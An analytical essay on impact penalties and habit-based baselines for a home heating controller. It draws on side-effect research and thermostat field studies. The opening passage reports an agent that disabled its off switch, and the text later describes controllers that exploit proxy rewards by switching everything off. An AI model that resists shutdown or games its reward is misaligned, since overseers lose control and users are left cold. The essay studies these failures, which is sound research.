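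Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five worlds. An agent using their full method, with the stepwise baseline, absolute differences and rollouts, behaved well in all five. With an inaction baseline, the agent put the rescued vase back. With a starting-state baseline, it blocked a pallet that was already moving. When the penalty counted only losses, it disabled its off switch. The auxiliary reward functions were random, and as few as five were enough to prevent a side effect. This is striking because random functions contain no information about what anybody wants. But the planning agents had perfect models of very small worlds, and doing nothing was harmless in all of them.

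### What "do nothing" means for a heater

Standing still is not harmless in a cold house, and it isn't clear what it means there. The phrase has at least three readings for the heater. The table gives the deviation of three policies under each, using the linear count of hours for the first two:

| Meaning of "do nothing" | Copy the user | On exactly when home | All off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heater is off | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0 |
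| The user runs the heater by hand | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| The heater stays as it is now | 1 per switch | 1 per switch | 1, then nothing |

Under the first reading, the all-off policy has zero deviation and the highest proxy reward, so it is the best policy at every λ. Raising λ increases its margin over heating exactly when someone is home, from 1.0 per hour at λ = 0 to 2.0 at λ = 2. Turner and colleagues list it as an advantage of their baseline that an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty, but an energy-saving controller can exploit this by leaving everything off.

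Penalising changes in attainable utility doesn't close this gap. The house described earlier warms or cools by half a degree an hour between 10 and 20 °C. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each hour at 20 °C, the house is at 15 °C and γ is 0.99, then heating for an hour raises the attainable reward by 2 per cent compared with leaving the heater off. The controller incurs a penalty of 0.02λ for heating and none for letting the house cool, even though the auxiliary reward is for keeping the house warm.

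The second reading gives the useful baseline. If the controller had never acted, the user would have kept running the heater by hand, much as the log shows. This baseline has an advantage over the log because it reflects the user's current circumstances. A family with a newborn, for example, would heat the house all day, whatever they did last winter. But nobody can observe what the family would have done without the controller, so the designer has to predict it, mainly from the log.

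The third reading amounts to the stepwise baseline if doing nothing means leaving the dial alone. The controller incurs a penalty for turning the heater off but not for leaving it off, because "off" is then the current setting. Each switch has a penalty of λ, and each hour without heating saves 2. With γ = 0.99, turning the heater off for good is worth about 200, so the controller does so at any λ below 200. Turning it off for an eight-hour absence and on again saves about 15 but takes two switches, so it is worthwhile only if λ is below about 8, and even then turning it off for good is better. No value of λ therefore makes the controller save energy only while the user is out. A user could turn the heater back on, and the controller would incur another penalty for turning it off, but the user would have to keep doing this.

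Rollouts don't help, because they are simulated as if the controller never acts again. A heater that goes off at nine in the morning therefore counts as off forever, even if the controller plans to turn it on at five. Lindner and colleagues make this objection using the example of an agent that can jump but can't plan its landing, and suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead. The penalty would then count eight hours of difference rather than a permanent one.

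### Looking for a safe baseline

The heater is a mild example of a wider problem. Lindner and colleagues argue that inaction can be disastrous in any task that needs continuous control. A car on a motorway will probably crash if its controller does nothing. Starting from an earlier state doesn't help if the controller took over from a human driver while the car was moving. An expert could write a safe policy as the baseline, but this takes time and isn't always possible. Lindner and colleagues call the design of safe baselines for such tasks an open problem.

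Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that a bad baseline makes harm acceptable as well as unavoidable. In their example, an agent is driving on a winding road, and the baseline is doing nothing. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. Similarly, a heating controller whose baseline is an unheated house could let the houseplants die of cold without any penalty.

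A bad baseline also makes it risky to start with a high λ and then lower it. Even with a safe baseline, Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of λ may be narrow, so a designer who lowers it in fixed steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely.

The problem has persisted since 2021. Naiff and Goel's review still lists the crashing car among the faults of the stepwise baseline, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses that baseline but penalises only harmful effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lets the designer choose a baseline action for each state, which need not be inaction, and adjusts the weight automatically as losses occur. Its guarantee holds only if a sufficiently cautious agent is safe, so someone still has to supply a safe action for every state.

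*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) deals with the ambiguity of "do nothing" more directly. Its baseline is a world without the agent, which still changes by its own dynamics and where people carry on as before. For the heater, the value of this baseline is the −0.56 per hour that the user achieved by hand. The paper adds a second reference point, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, and measures how bad an agent is by how far it falls from the first value towards the second. For example, if the heater were on at random for half of all hours, the true reward would be −1.25 per hour. The all-off controller gets −1.5, so it loses more than the user's habits had gained over chance. This measure is a way to judge a controller whose true reward is known, not a method for training one.

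An older suggestion comes closest to a solution for the heater. Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that doing nothing isn't always passive, as when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops. They proposed replacing inaction with a policy known to be safe but not very good, and improving on it from there. The user's past behaviour fits that description well, because it has kept the household warm but wastes a good deal of energy.

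Lindner and colleagues also discuss comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events, an idea they take from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. In a chaotic world, almost any action makes the future differ from the baseline in many ways, so a detailed comparison penalises almost everything and the agent stops acting. Averaging over events outside the agent's control avoids this. In 2021 they knew of no penalty that worked this way. Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy penalty, which compares how often each situation occurs under two policies, now comes close, though it uses a base policy as the baseline instead of inaction.

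### What each penalty misses

Even with the right baseline, in which the user runs the heater by hand, the impact penalty for a cold house is small or zero. Suppose the same house is at 10 °C under the controller when it would have been at 20 °C under the user. The heater can bring it back to 20 °C in 20 hours, so with γᵣ = 1 every temperature is still reachable and the deviation is zero. With γᵣ = 0.99, unreachability is 0.18 and relative reachability is about 0.05, whether or not anyone is at home.

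These numbers are small because the measures depend on what the controller could do, not on what it does. A controller that could warm the house at any time but never does has preserved all its options. Naiff and Goel point out that a more powerful agent can satisfy a reachability penalty more easily, because it can undo more of what it does. A heater strong enough to warm the house in one hour would reduce the unreachability of 20 °C from 0.18 to 0.01, but the user would be just as cold in the meantime.

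Impact penalties work best on permanent damage. Suppose the family is away for a fortnight in a hard frost, and a pipe in the loft bursts because the controller kept the heater off. The log shows the heater off in half of all empty hours, so these hours are fairly ordinary by the measure of a behaviour penalty. But if a state consists of one of the 21 temperatures and a pipe that is either whole or burst, the accident puts half of the 42 states out of reach, because the controller can't mend the pipe, and relative reachability with γᵣ = 1 is 0.5.

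| Event | χ² behaviour penalty | Relative reachability, γᵣ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First ever wash at three in the morning | Infinite | 0 |
| Heater always off while the user is home | 24 per occupied hour | 0 |
| Heater always off while the house is empty | 1 per empty hour | 0 |
| The same, with a burst pipe | 1 per empty hour | 0.5 |

Running the wash at three in the morning is new but harmless, since the laundry is clean by breakfast and every option is still open. A cold house is a harm that the user almost never chose, but it is reversible. Impact penalties are designed to ignore most reversible changes to let an agent do its work, so they will usually miss discomfort, which is nearly always reversible.

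A designer could subtract both penalties, each with its own weight. The controller would then have a reason to keep the occupied house warm and a reason to protect the pipes. Neither penalty alone provides both. The sum would still penalise the harmless wash, because adding a second penalty doesn't remove the first. Multiplying the penalties would avoid this, because an unfamiliar action with no lasting impact would have a penalty of zero. But with γᵣ = 1 the cold house would also have a penalty of zero, and the controller would go back to switching everything off. So the sum is the safer choice for this proxy, though it gives up some savings.

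### Deciding which changes matter

A designer who combines the penalties must still decide which changes are important. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant's controller that is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Some of the waste products are toxic and others, such as oxygen, are harmless. The controller looks for the reaction that produces the least waste for its output, but that waste may be mostly toxic. Raising the penalty's weight eventually shuts the plant down, while lowering it allows the toxic waste to be released. The heater's linear count has the same fault because it treats lost warmth and avoided waste alike.

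Attainable utility doesn't seem to solve this problem, even though the designer can choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what people value. For the heater, one of them could be the user's warmth, but the controller would then only have to remain able to provide it. If the designer put warmth directly into the main reward, the controller would have to provide it. Lindner and colleagues make the more general point that the auxiliary rewards can also be misspecified.

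Naiff and Goel accept that any useful measure of impact depends on what people care about, but think such a measure is easier to learn than a full account of their values. Overestimating an action's impact is less serious than underestimating it, because it only makes the agent more cautious than necessary. People may also agree about the size of a change when they disagree about its merits. Two people who disagree over whether to set the heating to 18 or 21 °C would both call a week without heating a big change. This argument seems sound for rare and drastic events, but it is weaker for everyday comfort, where the changes are small and their value depends on who is in the room.

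A behaviour penalty also depends on such judgements, but they are easier to overlook because the designer makes them when setting up the log. The penalty can protect warmth only if the log records occupancy. Amodei and colleagues raise the same issue with a spinning fan, which a designer can represent as either a constant feature of a room or a constantly changing one.

Once the log records the right variables, how much a departure matters can be judged partly from how consistently the user has behaved. Relative reachability, by contrast, weights every state equally unless someone provides other weights, which Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback.

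## Where habits and preferences come apart

People can be just as consistent about a mistake as about something they care about, so the consistency of a user's past behaviour doesn't reliably show how much a departure from it would matter to them.

### From habit to preference

The argument for penalising departures from past behaviour has three steps:

1. People act roughly in line with what they want.
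2. Their past behaviour therefore avoids the outcomes they most dislike.
3. A controller that stays close to that behaviour avoids those outcomes too.

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) give the best support for treating past behaviour as evidence of what people want. They point out that when a robot starts work in a place where people have been living, the place already suits those people. In their example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is still intact after Alice has been walking around the room. Few routes would have spared it by accident, so she probably cares about it.

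Their algorithm works backwards from that single observation. It considers the sequences of actions Alice could have taken before the robot arrived and looks for the reward function that makes the observed state of the room most probable. To model her choices, Shah and colleagues assume that she chooses almost at random between actions of similar value and nearly always takes an action that is much better than the others. In their formula for two actions, the natural logarithm of the odds of her choosing one over the other equals the difference in their values.

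The same formula can turn the heater's log into preferences, if we treat each hour as a separate choice:

| Situation | Share of hours heated | Value of heating implied by the log | True value of heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 96% | +3.2 | +3 |
| Away, forgets half the time | 50% | 0 | −2 |
| Away, forgets almost every time | 98% | +3.9 | −2 |

The model estimates the value of warmth at home almost exactly. It treats forgetting to turn off the heater as indifference, although the user loses 2 for every hour it heats an empty house. For someone who forgets almost every time, the model assigns more value to heating the empty house than the occupied one.

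Shah and colleagues tested their method in small grid worlds, where the robot combined the inferred reward with an incomplete instruction. They compared it with a penalty that closely resembles the habit penalty and uses the robot's starting state as its baseline.

| World | Penalty for changing the state | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | Robot avoids it | Robot avoids it |
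| Toy train moving on a track | Robot breaks the train to keep it in one place | Robot leaves it alone |
| Apple trees and a basket, no instruction | Robot does nothing | Robot picks apples |
| Train that needs a battery the instruction left out | Train runs down | Robot fits the battery |
| Vase far from Alice's usual route | Robot avoids it | Robot breaks it |

The penalty did badly wherever Alice wanted something to change. It did better than the algorithm in the last world, because the algorithm was given Alice's starting point and her route from there never went near the vase, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared about it. When the algorithm was not given her starting point, it protected this vase too. These are toy worlds in which Shah and colleagues wrote the features by hand and gave the robot the rules in advance, and they tuned the weight for every method they compared.

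### Where the argument breaks

The first step, that people act on what they want, is the easiest to doubt. The heater's user doesn't want to heat an empty house but does so out of forgetfulness. Ignorance has the same effect. Someone who sees an electricity bill once a month has little idea what an evening of heating costs, and may never have weighed that cost against the warmth.

Some people can't act on their wishes because they don't understand the equipment. In *Nudgeable, to a Degree*, Nelson-Poteet (2025) varied the default thermostat settings in 566 student rooms at the University of Delaware and then surveyed the residents. Some had kept the default only because they did not believe they could change it. In a log of their rooms, these residents would appear to consistently prefer whatever temperature the university had chosen.

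A longer log doesn't necessarily help. Shah and colleagues found that if their algorithm overestimated how long Alice had been acting, it inferred more strongly that she wanted the vase intact, but also that she hardly cared about apples, since she could have picked many more in that time. Similarly, ten years of leaving the heater on look like stronger evidence of a preference than one year, even if the user never thought about it.

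The designer could try to model the mistakes as well. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) does this with a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their moves in a simple grid world. Its main lesson for a habit penalty is that a few actions often fit several quite different explanations. People who looked at the same moves also came up with a range of explanations. For a heater that is nearly always on in an empty house, at least four are plausible:

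| Explanation | What the user would want while away |
|---|---|
| The user forgets | Heater off |
| The user wrongly believes that reheating the house takes more energy than keeping it warm | Heater off, once they know |
| The user likes to come home to a warm house | Heater off until shortly before they return |
| The user has a cat | Heater on |

All four can produce the same log. Recording more hours of the same habit would not distinguish them, but a sensor in the cat's bed might.

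In a shared home, the log over-represents whoever adjusts the thermostat most. Even that person's settings may reflect someone else's preference, since concern for other people's comfort was one of the main reasons that defaults persisted in Nelson-Poteet's study.

Poverty is a more serious problem because it undermines the second step, the claim that past behaviour avoids what people most dislike. Suppose a family can afford to heat only one occupied hour in five. Never heating the occupied house adds 0.125 to the χ² divergence, while always heating it adds 2, sixteen times as much. The penalty therefore discourages the controller from heating the house more, even though this would be an improvement for the family.

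As long as the family's income and the price of energy stay the same, a controller has no business spending their money differently, because they chose the cold over going without something else. But if they get a pay rise or a cheaper tariff, the penalty still discourages the controller from warming their home, because the log records the heating they could afford and not how much they disliked the cold. Poorer households may also be less likely to correct the controller. Ghesla et al. (2019) cite evidence that households with lower incomes and less education switch electricity contracts less often, and set out to test whether default contracts leave them worse off.

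People may also want things they have never had to act to get. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did nothing to arrange. A more ordinary case is a flat kept warm by the downstairs neighbours' heating. Its log shows the heater always off, so if the neighbours move out, the penalty will discourage the controller from turning it on. Illness, a new job or a baby can make an accurate record out of date just as quickly.

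The third step, from similar behaviour to similar outcomes, can fail even when the user has made no mistakes. Suppose the 2 per cent of hours that the user spent at home with the heater off all fell on mild spring evenings. The controller could leave the heater off for the same share of hours but choose the coldest nights of the year, when heating uses the most energy. If the log does not include outdoor temperature, the measured deviation from the user's behaviour would be zero.

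### When the habit is the waste

The heater's controller has done fairly well so far because the user forgot only half the time. Suppose instead that the heater is on in almost every hour the user is away, so "away, on" makes up 0.49 of the log and "away, off" makes up 0.01. The two entries for hours at home stay at 0.48 and 0.02.

Heating only when someone is home now has a χ² divergence of 24.5, because the controller has the heater off in an empty house 50 times as often as the user did. With the original log, the divergence was about 0.5. The last four rows show what the best controller does if the designer subtracts χ² with a weight of 1:

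| | Forgets half the time | Forgets almost every time |
|---|---|---|
| χ² for heating exactly when home | 0.5 | 24.5 |
| χ² for all off | 12.5 | 36.5 |
| True reward of copying the user | −0.56 | −1.04 |
| Occupied hours heated | 92% | 92% |
| Empty hours heated | 25% | 96% |
| Energy saved | 20% | 3% |
| True reward | −0.37 | −1.08 |

This user could save 48 per cent of their heating energy without spending any extra time in the cold, and could gain more from a controller than the original user. The penalty prevents nearly all of that saving. Because the user heated the occupied house slightly less consistently (96 per cent of hours) than the empty one (98 per cent), the penalty also causes the controller to remove about two hours of useful heating for every hour of wasted heating.

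At any finite weight λ, the best controller under this penalty leaves the user worse off than their own habits did.

Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee does not apply to this log either, because the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is about −0.16. The heater was off almost only when the user was at home in the cold, so saving energy was associated with discomfort.

Separate weights for occupied and empty hours would still work for both users, but the information about the empty house would then come from the designer rather than the log.

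### What people do with thermostats

*Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees* (Brown, Johnstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment that bears on how closely thermostat settings follow what people want. During the winter heating season, the researchers changed the default settings on thermostats in an OECD office building and recorded the settings that employees chose over six weeks.

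Lowering the default by 1 °C lowered the chosen setting by 0.38 °C on average. Brown and colleagues attribute 65 per cent of this, or about a quarter of a degree, to the occupants' behaviour. The evidence for that share is modest (p = 0.044). A cut of 1 °C reduced the chosen settings more than a cut of 2 °C did, and people who had adjusted their thermostats often before the experiment responded less to the default. According to the working-paper version of the study, shared offices showed no sign of following a different pattern from single ones.

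A log from that building would therefore partly record the default. The occupants may still have been comfortable. A person who is equally happy at 20 and 21 °C has no reason to touch the dial, and the smaller effect of the larger cut suggests that people do correct a default that goes too far. Office workers also don't usually pay for their own heating, so their settings are weak evidence of how they would trade warmth against money at home.

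Defaults also affected behaviour in the Delaware student rooms, in every version that Nelson-Poteet tried. In a follow-up experiment there, more efficient heating setpoints cut winter energy use by 28 per cent, and resetting the default every week cut it by another 9 per cent. Residents felt neutral or slightly positive about the study on average, but Nelson-Poteet calls the effect on their welfare unclear because some thought they couldn't change the setting.

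The largest of these studies took place in people's homes. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, analysed two field experiments with 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered. A random group received a free smart thermostat, and the rest kept the one they had. Over 18 months, the results were far from what engineers had predicted:

| | Engineers' prediction | Measured change |
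|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −1.3% | −0.09% |
| Natural gas | −4.0% | +1.70% |

Neither measured change was statistically significant. Nearly four million records of thermostat and user activity help to explain the missing savings. Households scheduled temperatures that were, on average, in line with official efficiency advice, but people overrode the schedule nearly 1.7 times a day, usually to a less efficient setting. When Brandon and colleagues looked only at households that chose efficient settings, they could reproduce the engineers' predictions. They warn against reading this comparison as causal, since those households may differ from the others in many ways.

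These thermostats did not use a habit penalty, so the experiment doesn't test the remedy directly. It does show how hard it can be to identify a household's habit. A family may schedule 18 °C for the evening and turn it up to 21 °C most nights. If the designer builds the baseline from the schedule, the penalty favours 18 °C, which the family keeps rejecting. If the designer uses the temperatures after overrides, the penalty favours 21 °C and preserves the extra energy use that made the savings disappear. The schedule might be what the family wants on reflection, or a good intention that nobody enjoys living with.

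Energy data alone can't settle this, because an override that wastes energy may still be good for the user. With λ = 0.5 on √χ² and the original log, the heater's controller heats 83 per cent of occupied hours and saves 43 per cent of the energy. If the user turned the heater on in every remaining cold hour, the saving would fall to 32 per cent and a utility would count those overrides as a failure, but the true reward would rise from −0.26 to 0 (ignoring the nuisance of getting up to do it).

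### Overrides as feedback

If overrides are evidence of what people want, a controller can learn from them directly. The designer can drop the comparison with past behaviour and instead penalise the controller by an amount c each time the user reverses one of its actions.

Suppose that in a cold occupied hour the user turns the heater on with probability p. Heating the house costs the controller 2. Leaving it cold costs nothing if the user doesn't react, and 2 + c if they do, because the heater then runs anyway. The controller therefore heats the occupied house when

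p(2 + c) > 2, or c > 2(1 − p)/p

| Chance that the user overrides in a cold hour | Smallest c that keeps the house warm |
|---|---|
| 100% | Anything above 0 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 18 |
| 2% | 98 |

Nobody is in the empty house to object, so the controller stops heating it at any c. This holds for both users, however often they used to forget, so overrides are a much better signal than habit for this kind of waste. The lower rows show the weakness of relying on overrides. The designer has to set c far higher for someone who is asleep or frail, or who doesn't know how the thermostat works, than for someone who complains at once, and has to know p to choose it.

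In a Delft master's thesis, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort*, Korkusuz (2024) trained an office temperature controller using rewards derived from simulated occupants' thermostat adjustments. Korkusuz chose these adjustments because people naturally make them when uncomfortable and because they need no extra equipment.

The results use the predicted mean vote, a standard estimate of how warm or cold people feel, in which zero is neutral. The controller trained on adjustments kept it between −0.6 and 0.6, while one trained on the predicted mean vote kept it between −0.2 and 0.2. So the controller could learn from the adjustments, but they showed only roughly what the occupant preferred. No real people took part, and their adjustments might be an even rougher guide to their preferences.

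Overrides also depend partly on what people are used to. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a paper on interpreting human behaviour as evidence about rewards, notes that people reward and punish a robot relative to their expectations of it. A family used to 22 °C may override a setting of 20 °C that another family would find warm. A family that has always been cold may never complain, so its feedback can still reflect poverty rather than preference.

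### Asking for requests and stated limits

Another approach is to have people say what they want before the controller acts. Wen, O'Neill and Maei (2014), in *Optimal Demand Response Using Device Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed a system for shifting electricity use to cheaper hours. Each request names a device, the time the user would like the job done, and how much the timing matters. The user can cancel a request that the system hasn't carried out yet, and later rates some of the completed and cancelled jobs. The controller minimises

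price × energy used + γ × dissatisfaction

where γ sets how much dissatisfaction counts against money. The system learns the dissatisfaction from the ratings, so nobody has to write down a formula for it in advance. If someone asks for a wash at eight in the evening and doesn't mind finding it done at midnight, their ratings will show that the delay is harmless. A penalty based on habit would keep charging for those four hours, because the user has always washed at eight.

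Requests also change what happens when people forget to turn something off. In this design, a request ends when the job is done, so a user who goes out without thinking about the heater leaves an unheated house. The system can start some jobs itself, such as cooling an office before staff arrive, and it learns from ratings of these as well.

Wen and colleagues use the user's existing pattern only as a baseline. They compare the controller's total cost with that of running every job at the time the user asked for, and do not penalise the controller for choosing another time. Habit still has an influence in two other ways. The system learns from past requests when new ones are likely to arrive, and people may ask for eight o'clock simply because they always have.

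The method depends on treating a rating as an exact measure of dissatisfaction with the timing, although Wen and colleagues suggest that adding random noise would be more realistic. They also assume that people ignore energy prices when making and rating requests, because each decision involves too little money to be worth the effort. This keeps complaints about the bill out of the ratings. But if people do ignore prices, that is also a reason to doubt that their ordinary habits show how they weigh comfort against cost.

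Sumayli and Anubi object that fixed penalty weights don't adjust as people's lives change. Users of their three-mode system can switch modes at any time, for the whole house or for one appliance. During training, the program picked modes at random for each appliance, so the controller learned to handle all of them and doesn't need retraining when someone switches.

The costs for each appliance show why separate choices are useful. Moving from the default mode to the moderate one saved $1.59 on the test day. Charging the car at cheaper times accounted for 99 cents of that, while heating and cooling accounted for only 33 cents. A user could therefore get most of the saving without any change in room temperature. In the most flexible mode, heating and cooling saved $1.24, but only by letting the temperature range over four degrees.

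This approach relies less on past behaviour than a habit penalty does, because the user states the limits. But its temperature limits are still deviations from a standard setting, here 23 °C, so a household that likes 19 °C would need a different centre as well as a different width. No real users chose the modes in the simulation. The experiments on defaults suggest that if a manufacturer shipped the system in moderate mode, many people would leave it there. The designer would again have to decide whether that counted as a preference.

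### A safeguard instead of a model of welfare

A defender of the habit penalty can accept most of this. The penalty is meant to stop a controller with a crude reward from doing something much worse than the user has ever experienced. A record full of minor mistakes can still serve that purpose, and the penalty doesn't have to describe what makes the user's life go well. For example, the penalty protected the vase far from Alice's route without any evidence that she cared about it, while the method that tried to work out what she wanted broke the vase.

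This is the strongest argument for the penalty, and it lowers the standard the record has to meet. The user's habits only have to be tolerable, not good, and they must rarely lead to the outcomes the user most fears. The forgetful user meets that standard, since heating an empty house wastes money but harms nobody. The family that can't afford to heat its home does not, because the outcome it most needs to avoid is already common in its log. Nor does someone whose circumstances have changed so much that the old routine has become dangerous.

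Even for a user who forgets almost every time, the penalty can at best prevent harm, since a very large λ changes nothing and any smaller λ makes them worse off. To help them, the controller needs another source of information about which habits they would be glad to lose.

Asking the user one question can be enough to correct the baseline. If the user confirms that the heater should be off when everyone is out, the designer can set the baseline to "off" for empty hours and keep using the log for occupied hours. The χ² divergence then falls from 24.5 to 0.02 for heating exactly when someone is home, but is still 12 for switching everything off. With λ = 1, the controller heats during 92 per cent of occupied hours and no empty ones, and the true reward rises from −1.08 to −0.12.

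The controller can use the log to decide what to ask. The log shows that about half of this user's heating goes into an empty house, so it is worth interrupting the user to ask whether to turn the heating down during those hours, but probably not to ask about the hall light. The user with a cat would say no to less heating, and the controller would keep the house warm.
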